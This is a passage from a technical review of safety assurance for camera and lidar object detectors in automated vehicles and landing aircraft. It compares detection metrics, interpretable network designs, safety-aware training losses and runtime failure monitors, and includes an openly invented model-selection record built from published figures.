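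Confidence scores also differ between detectors. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. Without calibration, the same threshold can be strict for one detector and lenient for another, which may partly explain the gap between ALFNet and Cascade R-CNN in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' experiment. Comparing detectors at the same number of false alarms per image is fairer.

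### Why a benchmark can favour the wrong detector

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, ten of them close to the car. Detector A finds 85 of the distant pedestrians and five of the close ones. Detector B finds 75 of the distant pedestrians and all ten close ones. If neither raises a false alarm, average precision is 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B, so A scores higher even though it misses half of the pedestrians close to the car.

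The same thing happens with real detectors. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 single-stage pedestrian detectors with the same kind of head, 11 for each of four ways of extracting features from the image. They compared the benchmark with their own measure for clearly visible people in the foreground, within about 22 metres. Their measure is also a log-average miss rate, but it counts only "ghost" detections as false alarms.

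| Feature extraction | Benchmark miss rate (mean) | Foreground miss rate (mean and 95% interval) | Runs that missed a foreground pedestrian at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 9.1% | 1.6% (1.2–2.0) | 1 of 11 |
| MDLA | 10.5% | 2.8% (2.5–3.1) | 0 of 11 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% (1.9–2.4) | 2 of 11 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% (1.2–2.5) | 4 of 11 |

HRNet ranks first on both miss rates, but the other three rank in opposite orders on the two. The order reverses mainly because distant people dominate the benchmark. Among the clearly visible pedestrians in the test images, 1,269 were in the background and 348 in the foreground. Mean average precision has the same weakness whenever distant objects outnumber close ones.

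Both miss rates also average over nine settings, while a car uses one. At a confidence threshold of 0.01, which keeps almost every box, 37 of the 44 detectors found everybody in the foreground and the other seven missed one person each. MDLA, the worst on the foreground average, was the only design with no misses in any run. (The differences in that column are too small to prove much.)

Such a low threshold causes many false alarms. At the highest threshold that still gave each detector its lowest foreground miss rate, even the best result was 0.48 ghosts per image. At ten images per second, the car's detector would report almost five nonexistent pedestrians every second, and later software would have to remove them without removing a real one. The right threshold also varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so a team has to set it again for every model it trains.

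Finding all 348 people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.86% would still find them all about one time in twenty if its misses were independent.

Developers can improve the foreground result without changing the architecture. In his dissertation, Feifel retrained the four designs and used the foreground measure, instead of the benchmark, to choose which version of the network to keep from each run. MDLA's foreground miss rate fell from 2.61% to 1.16%, and CSP-ResNet-50's from 2.30% to 1.47%. However, he used the same images to choose the versions and to report the results, so part of the improvement is probably luck.

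### Prototypes and body parts

A reviewer cannot learn from any of these comparisons why a detector missed someone. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, argues that safety assessment requires access to the network's internal representation in terms people can understand. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an output are not enough, because each one explains only a single image. One alternative is to build the network so that it compares each new input with learned examples, called prototypes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin reported that such networks had so far been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

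Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, built a pedestrian detector of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A ResNet-50 backbone and some added layers turn the image into a grid with one cell for every four by four pixels. Each cell holds 256 numbers.
2. The network measures the distance *d* between those numbers and each of four prototypes, which are also lists of 256 numbers.
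3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + 0.0001)). A distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4 and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7. A weighted sum of the rescaled similarities determines the score for a pedestrian centred on that cell.
4. A separate layer predicts the person's height, and the software sets the width to 0.41 times the height.

Two extra terms in the loss (the error score that training reduces) pull the cells at pedestrians' centres towards the prototypes and push background cells away. This made it possible to write six low-level requirements, such as that the latent space (the space of these 256-number lists) be explicitly structured, and to trace each one to particular learned parameters and lines of code. This extends the trace slightly past the point where it normally breaks.

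Using prototypes reduced accuracy little, if at all. The benchmark miss rate was 13.8% for the detector with prototypes and 14.9% for a simplified version of the detector it was based on. The full version of that earlier detector reached 11.0%, but it had refinements that were left out of the other two.

The safety benefit is harder to establish. The authors describe their evidence for it as qualitative and call for measurable test cases, but they do not reject it. They accept that the feature extraction, by far the largest part of the network, remains uninterpretable. A reviewer can therefore learn that the network scored a crouching worker as background because its features for the worker were far from every prototype, but not why the backbone produced those features. In addition, some of the people the detector missed were close to a prototype.

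The prototypes also represent whole pedestrians rather than parts of them. When Feifel returned to the design in his dissertation, he looked at the five pedestrians closest to each prototype and found it hard to tell what distinguished the prototypes from one another. With prototypes, the miss rate for people in the foreground was 0.16%, against 1.16% for the ordinary detector. Only 416 people were in that category, so the difference is about four people. A single miss is 0.24%, so an average of 0.16% must include settings with no misses. The result therefore depends on how the calculation treats those settings, because it averages logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined. For people further away, the prototypes raised the miss rate from 3.07% to 3.66%.

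His next detector uses named body parts. Training gives the head, torso, arm and leg each a reference point in the latent space. The network labels an image patch "head" if the patch's latent vector lies close enough to the head's reference point. The detector outputs a map of body parts alongside its boxes, so a reviewer can see that it found, say, a torso but no legs.

He compared it with a detector that also marks body parts but has no reference points, using synthetic images with 2,083 clearly visible people in the foreground. At 0.1 ghosts per image, the new detector missed 2.06% of these people and the other missed 2.26%. At one false alarm of any kind per image, the new detector missed 1.92% and the other 1.73%. Each difference amounts to about four people, so neither detector was clearly better.

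Feifel concludes that interpretability does not necessarily reduce performance. That is fair for this comparison, but the baseline already marked body parts as an extra task. On real images, adding that task to a plain detector raised the foreground miss rate for all four feature extractors, for example from 1.00% to 2.65% with HRNet. When only ghosts counted as false alarms, it lowered the miss rate for three of them. The effect of interpretability on performance therefore depends on which false alarms matter for the vehicle.

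As evidence for a safety case, he offers a statistical test showing that body parts lie closer to their reference points than background does. But the test covers only patches that the network labelled correctly, and it can label a patch correctly only if the patch is close to the right reference point, so a positive result was almost guaranteed. He also scored the separation on a scale from −1 to 1, this time including body parts the network missed. The new detector got 0.91 and the baseline −0.19, which is much better evidence that the training did what he intended. The score still doesn't show where the missed pedestrians lie, which is the most important information for a safety case.

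The body-part structure may help when the training images are synthetic. When trained only on synthetic images and tested on real streets, the body-part detector missed 10.0% of foreground pedestrians and the baseline missed 11.7%. Further training on unlabelled real photographs reduced the miss rate to 3.1%. The baseline trained on labelled real photographs missed only 0.24%, so good labels helped far more than the structure did.

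### Named concepts and separated causes

A concept bottleneck applies the same idea more strictly. The network first calculates a score for each named concept, such as "head" or "wheel", and then computes its answer from those scores alone. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov et al., 2024) describes a known problem, concept leakage, in which the scores also carry other information that improves accuracy. For instance, the score for "leg" might rise slightly whenever there is pavement in the picture, and a reviewer who assumed that it reflected only legs would misunderstand the detector.

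Lee and colleagues also give a reason to hesitate over transformers. Nearly all methods for finding concepts in part of an image rely on a direct link between feature-map cells and places in the image. This link exists in older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, but not in vision transformers. Miller and colleagues' technique for tracing lost objects does not cover transformer detectors either, so a team that chooses a transformer gives up some of the best-developed tools for analysing misses.

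A team can also look for concepts in a detector it already has. Schwalbe describes training a simple model, often a linear one, to predict from the network's internal values whether a patch contains a head. If the model predicts well, those values contain the information, though the detector may not use it.

Disentangled designs are meant to give each independent cause of variation its own internal number. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes one for an aircraft on a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. These "content" variables must be separate from each other and from "style", such as the time of day or the airport. Training uses pairs of images that share, for example, the same distance from the centreline. The program averages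 the corresponding internal number across the pair, so nobody has to label the distance itself. A linear model then turns the internal numbers into the final estimate.

Valentin turns the requirement into tests that a certifier could run. The first checks that each true content variable can be predicted from exactly one internal number, and the second checks that the style can't be predicted from any content number. A third withholds some combinations of features from training and checks the model on them. The first two tests use linear models, so they could miss a style variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

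This suits a runway because two numbers give all the information the aircraft needs, but no similar list exists for a person. Schwalbe points out that disentangled features need not match human concepts, and that human concepts are often not independent (a head usually comes with a torso). The runway network also estimates a position and does not look for objects, so passing its tests would not show that it could detect a vehicle left on the runway.

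Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, doubt that appearance can ever be enough to identify an object. A cyclist is a person riding something they propel themselves, whatever it looks like, so a network will always miss some odd-looking cyclists. They propose a fast network based on prototypes or examples, backed by slower reasoning about concepts when there is time. They argue for this design but report no experiments.

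When there is no time, they would have the network pass on every class it cannot rule out. Suppose someone is walking a bicycle and the network outputs 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. The car's software then chooses an action that is safe for both a cyclist and a pedestrian. If the scores are calibrated, the true class is one of those two at least 95% of the time. This handles confusion between classes, but only after an earlier stage has found the object. The more common kind of miss is an object scored as background, and the method would help with that only if "background" were one of the classes and the car could act safely on it.

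### Training for the safety requirement

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, so another option is to include the safety requirement in the loss. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) does this for PIXOR, a single-stage detector that finds cars in lidar data and represents the scene from above. For each cell of a grid, PIXOR outputs the probability of a car and six numbers for its heading, position and size.

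Many planners keep a fixed buffer around each box, so an error in the box can cause a collision only if it exceeds the buffer. Cheng therefore defines a critical area near the car in which the detector must find every vehicle to within a set tolerance. Where there is a vehicle, his new loss is zero if the probability exceeds the detection threshold and each of the six numbers is within its tolerance. Otherwise, it grows with the amount by which these limits are missed. The usual loss reaches zero only for a perfect match, so it keeps pushing the network towards precision that the planner does not need.

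He also proves how large the buffer has to be. Suppose a vehicle is 6 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and the detector predicts its size exactly, its heading to within 10 degrees, and its position to within 10 centimetres in each direction. The position error requires a buffer of 14 centimetres on every side. The heading error adds 50 centimetres on each side and 17 centimetres at each end. A box enlarged by these amounts always contains the real vehicle. Most of the sideways buffer comes from the heading error, so a developer who wants a smaller buffer would tighten the heading tolerance first.

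The guarantee covers only labelled examples on which the loss has reached zero, so the detector can still miss a car altogether in a new scene. A second version of the loss allows for small disturbances, but it applies them to the backbone's output rather than to the lidar data, so it does not show how much rain or dirt the detector tolerates.

Non-maximum suppression could undo the guarantee by deleting the box that contains the vehicle and keeping a neighbour with a higher score. Cheng replaces it in the critical area with "non-max-inclusion", which draws one large box around all the overlapping ones. In his trial, up to 20 boxes belonged to a single car, and the combined box could be 60% wider and 30% longer than the original. A car 1.8 metres wide would then appear 2.9 metres wide. On a narrow street, an automated vehicle might fail to pass parked cars that leave it plenty of room.

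Cheng's evaluation is preliminary and includes no miss rates. Some ordinary PIXOR networks already had zero loss at the small disturbance he tried, so the trial could not show that the new training made networks safer. His critical area extended 30 metres ahead. By Feifel and colleagues' braking formula, that is enough at 30 km/h, but a car at 50 km/h on a slippery road needs about 45 metres.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) is about a car that parks itself. The detector must place pedestrians correctly within a set distance and give them a "sufficiently large dimension". IoU is a poor measure of this because it penalises a box that is too large as well as one that is too small.

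For the same pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a box of 60 by 120 pixels that surrounds the whole person has an IoU of 4,000 / 7,200, or 0.56. A box of 30 by 100 pixels that cuts off an arm has an IoU of 0.75, so it scores better even though the car might hit the arm. SafeOD, the method that Esen and Liao use, divides the shared area by the area of the real object instead. This intersection over ground truth is 1 for the large box and 0.75 for the small one. A box around the entire image would also score 1, so something else must keep the boxes reasonably tight. SafeOD combines the measure with a ratio of distances, presumably because a car can also hit someone whom the detector places too far away.

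They fine-tuned two copies of the FCOS3D detector on simulated car parks for ten epochs, one with the new loss and one with a standard loss. Both made a similar number of accurate predictions, but the copy trained with the new loss made far fewer unsafe ones. This is better evidence than Cheng's because it isolates the effect of the loss. But the safety measure and the new loss reward the same thing, so some improvement was to be expected. A stronger test would count collisions in the simulator.

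Both methods mainly improve the boxes around objects the detector has found, and badly adjusted boxes caused few of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced. Cheng's loss also penalises a low probability, but so does the ordinary loss.

### Weights that somebody else trained

Many of these detectors started from pretrained weights. Feifel and colleagues took all their backbones from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set only the added layers to random starting values. The spread between their 11 runs per design shows how much the results depend on those random values, but it would not reveal a weakness in the ImageNet weights, which could affect all 11 runs.

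In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén describe the usual practice of taking the "best available" pretrained network and fine-tuning it until it is accurate enough. They work on avionics and warn that this practice may not be suitable for safety-critical functions.

When a team fine-tunes a detector from weights trained by a supplier, its safety case can record exactly which file it used, where the file came from and what the supplier has published about it. The team can also test the finished detector as thoroughly as one it trained from scratch. However, it cannot claim that the original training data was complete, balanced or correctly labelled for the task, because it never had the chance to check. The claims about data in the third stage of AMLAS therefore cover only the images used for fine-tuning.

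If nobody outside the supplier knows which images were used in the original training, those images may have included a public test set, which would make the detector's score on that set too high. The simplest remedy is to test the detector on photographs taken after the supplier released the weights. The problem matters most for foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many purposes, often with few published details about that data.

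Pretrained weights can also weaken a second channel, because two camera detectors that start from the same backbone may inherit the same blind spot, even if separate teams fine-tuned them on separate images. Training from scratch avoids the problems of pretrained weights. The SMIRK team trained YOLOv5s this way, but for a simulated road far simpler than a real one.

### A selection record

The following record is invented, but its figures come from Feifel and colleagues and Feifel's dissertation. The detector is meant to trigger emergency braking in a car that drives at up to 30 km/h on city streets in daylight. The team fixed the criteria and their weights before seeing any results.

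| Criterion | Weight | HRNet | MDLA | CSP-ResNet-50 | FPN-ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground miss rate, mean of 11 runs | 50 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Miss rate for heavily occluded people, one run | 30 | 41.6% | 45.2% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Runs that missed a foreground pedestrian at a threshold of 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Score out of 100 | | 95 | 34 | 47 | 38 |

On each criterion, the best candidate gets all the points, the worst gets none, and the others get a proportional share. The team chooses HRNet. This choice hardly depends on the criteria's weights, since MDLA would overtake HRNet only if the last criterion counted for more than three quarters of the total. HRNet is the largest of the four networks, and if it proves too slow on the car's computer, CSP-ResNet-50 replaces it. CSP-ResNet-50 still ranks first among the other three when the team recalculates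 the scores without HRNet.

The record also lists the options that the team rejected or put off:

- F2DNet has a much lower miss rate for heavily occluded people, at 32.6%. The team has no foreground results or repeated runs for it, and will test it if HRNet fails the requirement for people who step out from behind vehicles.
- The prototype detector showed no clear loss of accuracy in the foreground. The team rejected it because nobody could tell its prototypes apart, so the longer trace would explain little.
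- The body-part detector is easier to inspect, but its comparison with a matched baseline used synthetic images. The team would also have to label body parts in its own photographs.

The last part of the record names the weaknesses that remain, and who has to deal with them:

| Remaining weakness | Action |
|---|---|
| The test images show only 348 people in the foreground | The verification team collects enough new images to support the required miss rate |
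| The developers chose the network version on the same images that produced the scores | The verification team uses images that the developers have never seen |
| There are no separate results for children, work clothes or unusual poses | The verification team applies the limit on misses to each group |
| Even the best of the 44 detectors produced 0.48 ghosts per image at its lowest foreground miss rate | The vehicle engineers add tracking or a second sensor, and count the real people that it filters out |
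| Nobody has tested the candidates with sensor noise or a dirty lens | The developers run these tests before they freeze the design |
| The backbone's weights come from ImageNet | The architects choose a different backbone for any second camera channel |

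## Experiments on runtime monitors

Any detector will sometimes fail in service, and a runtime monitor is meant to catch those failures. SMIRK's autoencoder caught false detections, but it also led to many more missed pedestrians. Researchers have tested several other designs on runways, street scenes and lidar data. To judge a monitor, we need to know both how many errors it catches and how many good outputs it rejects.

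### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort runtime monitors by what each one looks for. An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the detector it monitors is getting the current input wrong. The team built one of each for a detector that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing.

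Their operating-domain monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Roll and yaw must stay within ±10 degrees, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the detector processes it. These rules are ordinary code that a reviewer can trace, but they cover only part of the stated domain, which also requires clear daylight, good weather and a fully visible runway. The data had no weather records, so the monitor could not check for fog or rain. It also used the exact position stored with each image, whereas a real aircraft would have to rely on navigation sensors, which have errors.

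The out-of-distribution monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The team fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and marked the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values is extreme. It can detect dusk or a badly exposed picture, but probably not a fire engine on the runway, which would barely change any of the four properties.

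For the third monitor the team used box abstraction, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced in *Outside the Box*. Despite the name, these boxes have nothing to do with the boxes drawn around objects. The method has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record the values in one layer, usually close to the output.
2. Discard the values from examples that the network got wrong.
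3. Group the remaining values of each class into clusters.
4. For each cluster, note the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
5. In operation, accept an output only if the layer's values lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two neurons and five training inputs of one class, which produce the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new input with the values (0.03, 0.35) passes, and one with (0.20, 0.35) triggers an alarm. However, (0.04, 0.39) also passes, although no training input came close to having both values. Falling inside the box therefore doesn't prove that the output is correct. Clustering helps because several small boxes enclose less empty space than one large box.

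The check is very fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron. Dario and colleagues apply it to the last layer before YOLOv5's output, once for every box the detector returns. A recent variant, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), monitors several convolutional layers. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that the limits can also support a formal proof. The proof covers only layer values within the limits, and the monitor signals when a real input produces values outside them.

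### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures. Safety gain is the amount of hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the amount that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. Dario and colleagues use the simplest version, in which every image counts equally.

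Suppose a detector processes ten images and gets three wrong. A monitor rejects four of the images, two that the detector got wrong and two that it got right.

- The safety gain is 2/10 = 0.2, for the two errors caught.
- The residual hazard is 1/10 = 0.1, for the error that got through.
- The availability cost is 2/10 = 0.2, for the two good outputs thrown away.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's original error rate, here 0.3. The monitor accepted six images, and the detector was wrong on one of them, so the error rate among accepted images is 17%, compared with 30% across all ten. A monitor that rejected four of the ten images at random would catch 1.2 of the three errors on average, so catching two is only slightly better than chance.

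The full definitions allow some errors to count more than others. Suppose the two errors that the monitor caught involved pedestrians on a distant pavement, with a hazard of 0.1 each, and the one it missed involved a pedestrian in front of the car, with a hazard of 1. The safety gain is only 0.02, and the residual hazard is still 0.1. If each needless rejection also makes the car brake sharply, with a hazard of 0.2, the safety gain falls to −0.02. The monitor has made the car less safe, although it caught two of the three errors. The simple version cannot show this because it treats every rejected image as safe.

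### The runway experiment

The supplied training data, a public set called LARD, contained 12,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. The team could check only position and attitude against the stated operating domain, but even that ruled out 36% of the images. The team deleted those and split the remaining 7,868 by runway, so that no runway appeared in both the training and validation data. It then fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a very small detector.

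The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or returned a false box. The team required an IoU of at least 0.7, because a landing system needs a more precise box than most applications do.

In the table, the columns for rejected images and for errors among accepted images follow from the three published measures.

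| Monitors | Images rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating domain + out-of-distribution | 34.9% | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
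| Operating domain + box abstraction | 27.7% | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution + box abstraction | 27.3% | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Box abstraction alone achieved nearly the same error rate while rejecting 11%.

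The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors hardly beat chance. Rejecting 20.5% of the images at random would give a safety gain of about 0.041, and the operating-domain monitor achieved 0.046. The out-of-distribution monitor achieved 0.041, against 0.039 by chance. Box abstraction did much better relative to chance, with 0.040 against 0.021.

Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors together gain nearly as much as the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence that they do. The separate gains sum to 0.127, and the combination achieved 76% of that. Three monitors that rejected images at random and independently, at the same rates, would achieve about 85% of the sum of their separate gains.

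The loss of availability is a somewhat unfair measure of the operating-domain monitor. The monitor should reject an image from outside the domain even if the detector finds the runway, because the safety case does not cover such images. About a fifth of the test images were outside the permitted range. The share might be far smaller on real approaches, in which case the loss would be too.

Box abstraction has a more serious gap. It checks the values behind each returned box, so if the detector returns nothing, the monitor has nothing to check. The published precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply about 1,990 boxes for 2,212 images, so at least 220 images had none. (The published figures do not quite fit together. With one runway per image, a recall of 0.781 means that at least 21.9% of images were wrong, and the table gives 20.2%.)

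Every test image showed a runway, so a rule that raises an alarm whenever the detector returns nothing would have caught all of these misses without rejecting any correct output. Its safety gain would have been about 0.10, as much as the three monitors achieved together. The rule works only because a landing aircraft always has a runway ahead of it. It would not suit a pedestrian detector, which should return an empty list most of the time.

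### Blurred, foggy and noisy images

In a second experiment, the team degraded the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. This produced 15 versions of the test set. The operating-domain monitor could not respond to any of them, because the recorded positions stayed the same, so the team tested only the other two monitors.

The out-of-distribution monitor left a residual hazard of zero in six of the 15 versions, but it rejected practically every image in all six. This is reasonable for the strongest noise, since the detector was wrong in 82% of those images. With the weakest noise, however, the detector was right in 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. That may be true of a faulty camera, but fog can last for days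 at an airport.

In six of the other nine versions, the detector's error rate was at least as high on the images the monitor accepted as on the whole set. In the thinnest fog, for example, the monitor rejected 40% of the images, and the detector's error rate was 24.2% on all the images and 25.5% on the accepted ones. The monitor detected that the images looked different, but this did not identify which ones the detector would get wrong.

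Under the strongest noise, box abstraction rejected 46% of the images the detector got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because a wrong output could have no boxes for the monitor to check, while a correct one always had at least one. The team recommends running the out-of-distribution monitor first, so that box abstraction only has to handle fairly normal images. It also concludes that availability with these monitors is too low for safety-critical systems.

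### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Developers use unfamiliarity as a warning sign because networks generally do worse on data unlike their training data. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), by members of the group that defined the three measures, tested how much this matters. It simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor, which rejected every image from an unfamiliar set and accepted every image from the ordinary test set.

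The experiments covered two kinds of image classifier and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. In some sets, every image showed something the network had no class for, so its answer had to be wrong. On these sets, the perfect monitor still usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary test images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

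Brightness also shows the opposite problem, in which a monitor rejects images that the network classifies correctly. Doubling the brightness of small test photographs lowered one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for every error it caught. Accuracy was 55% at three times the original brightness and 38% at four times. Nothing in this decline marks the point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution, so whoever builds the test set has to choose one.

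A wrong output is much easier to define, at least on labelled images. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to score every monitor by the errors it catches and the correct outputs it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, uses the same criterion. Scoring monitors this way can change which one looks best. These experiments used classifiers and small images, so the percentages may not carry over to detectors, but the distinction still applies.

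A more recent monitor for landing aircraft scored very well on a test that did not involve the model's own errors. Guidance from the aviation regulator EASA covers monitoring a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of the internal representation for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They described the network's internal values as combinations of 512 learned patterns, and trained the monitor to accept an image only if enough of 34 selected patterns were present. About 78% of the selected patterns occurred at similar rates in images from four sources, which suggests that most of them relate to runways rather than to the look of one simulator.

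The monitor reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the bad images in this test were crops that left all four corners of the runway outside the picture. The result therefore shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is there, but not that it would detect when the network misplaces a visible corner. Valentin and colleagues explain that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres, and the network's average error was 4.4 pixels.

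### Learning from the detector's own misses

Developers can also train a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for a YOLOv8 person detector. Its monitor, KGFP, is trained on images that are labelled unsafe if the detector missed even one person.

KGFP compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from YOLOv8's feature maps, and the other from DINO, a vision foundation model trained on unlabelled images. Small added networks turn each description into a vector of 64 numbers. They are trained so that the two vectors point in the same direction for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. At runtime, KGFP calculates the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and accepts the image if the cosine is above 0.843. Two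 random vectors of this length are almost always close to a right angle, so an image that neither network can interpret should cause an alarm.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that KGFP rejected 5% of the safe validation images. On the COCO test photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all the people, and 84.5% of the people in the images KGFP accepted. Recall rose because KGFP excluded difficult images, not because YOLOv8 found more people. The gain therefore means little without the share of test photographs rejected, which the paper does not report.

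The two recall figures give a minimum for the share of people in rejected images. The detector finds 643 of every 1,000 people overall, and 84.5% of the people in accepted images. Even if all 643 were in accepted images, those images would contain only 643 / 0.845 = 761 people, so at least 239 of the 1,000, or 24%, must be in rejected images. The real share is probably higher, because the detector will have found some people in rejected images too. Rejected images may also be unusually crowded. A picture of twenty people is more likely to include a miss than a picture of one, so KGFP may partly have learned to reject crowds. A comparison with a simple rule that rejects images with many boxes would have been useful.

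KGFP's results are still much better than those of monitors based on unfamiliarity. Rejecting images at random would leave recall at 64.3%, and three unfamiliarity measures raised it to only 65.1–65.5%. Part of KGFP's advantage comes from the failure labels, which those three did not use. A network trained on the labels with only DINO's description reached 69.1%. A version that used both descriptions, but an ordinary classifier in place of the angle, reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the two descriptions, and the angle adds less than one percentage point.

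The team also applied the same threshold to six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. With KGFP, average recall on accepted images was 34.2%, so the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in them. Average recall was 32.8% with a nearest-neighbour monitor, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and 29.1% with no monitor. The nearest-neighbour monitor did better than KGFP on sketches. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to a car, recall was 71.4% with KGFP, 68.3% with the nearest-neighbour monitor and 66.1% with no monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for new kinds of image too, but its own results contradict this.

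KGFP has to run DINO alongside the detector, and the team did not measure the delay this adds. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) avoids this extra computation by using only values the detector has already calculated. Its monitor, Layer Feature Attention, averages the feature maps at four depths of the backbone and learns how much weight to give each depth. It then predicts whether the detector has missed any vehicle or person in the frame. Because it uses features of the whole frame, it works even when the detector returns no boxes.

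The table compares LFA with a monitor that uses only the backbone's last layer, on two street-scene datasets, KITTI and BDD100K.

| Detector and data | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Error frames overlooked, last layer | Error frames overlooked, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
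| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

LFA had the higher AUROC every time, but with DETR on KITTI it missed more than three times as many error frames. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, though a vehicle uses only one. Keser and Knoll do not report how often LFA raised an alarm on good frames, so the 3% in the last row could come from raising an alarm on almost every frame. They attribute some false alarms to objects the annotators forgot to label. In both of their examples, the detector had found the unlabelled object, so it had missed nothing and the alarm was still false.

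*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports false alarms in full. Its monitor works with CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. The monitor calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel in selected feature maps. A small network then processes these statistics over four successive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side.

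Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95% of error frames, using four frames reduced false alarms from 82% of good frames to 76%. Errors occurred in 15% of the 6,019 test frames, and we can use this rate to calculate how often a vehicle would have false alarms and missed errors at different thresholds.

| Error frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm | All frames with an alarm | Errors among frames without an alarm |
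|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 3.6% |

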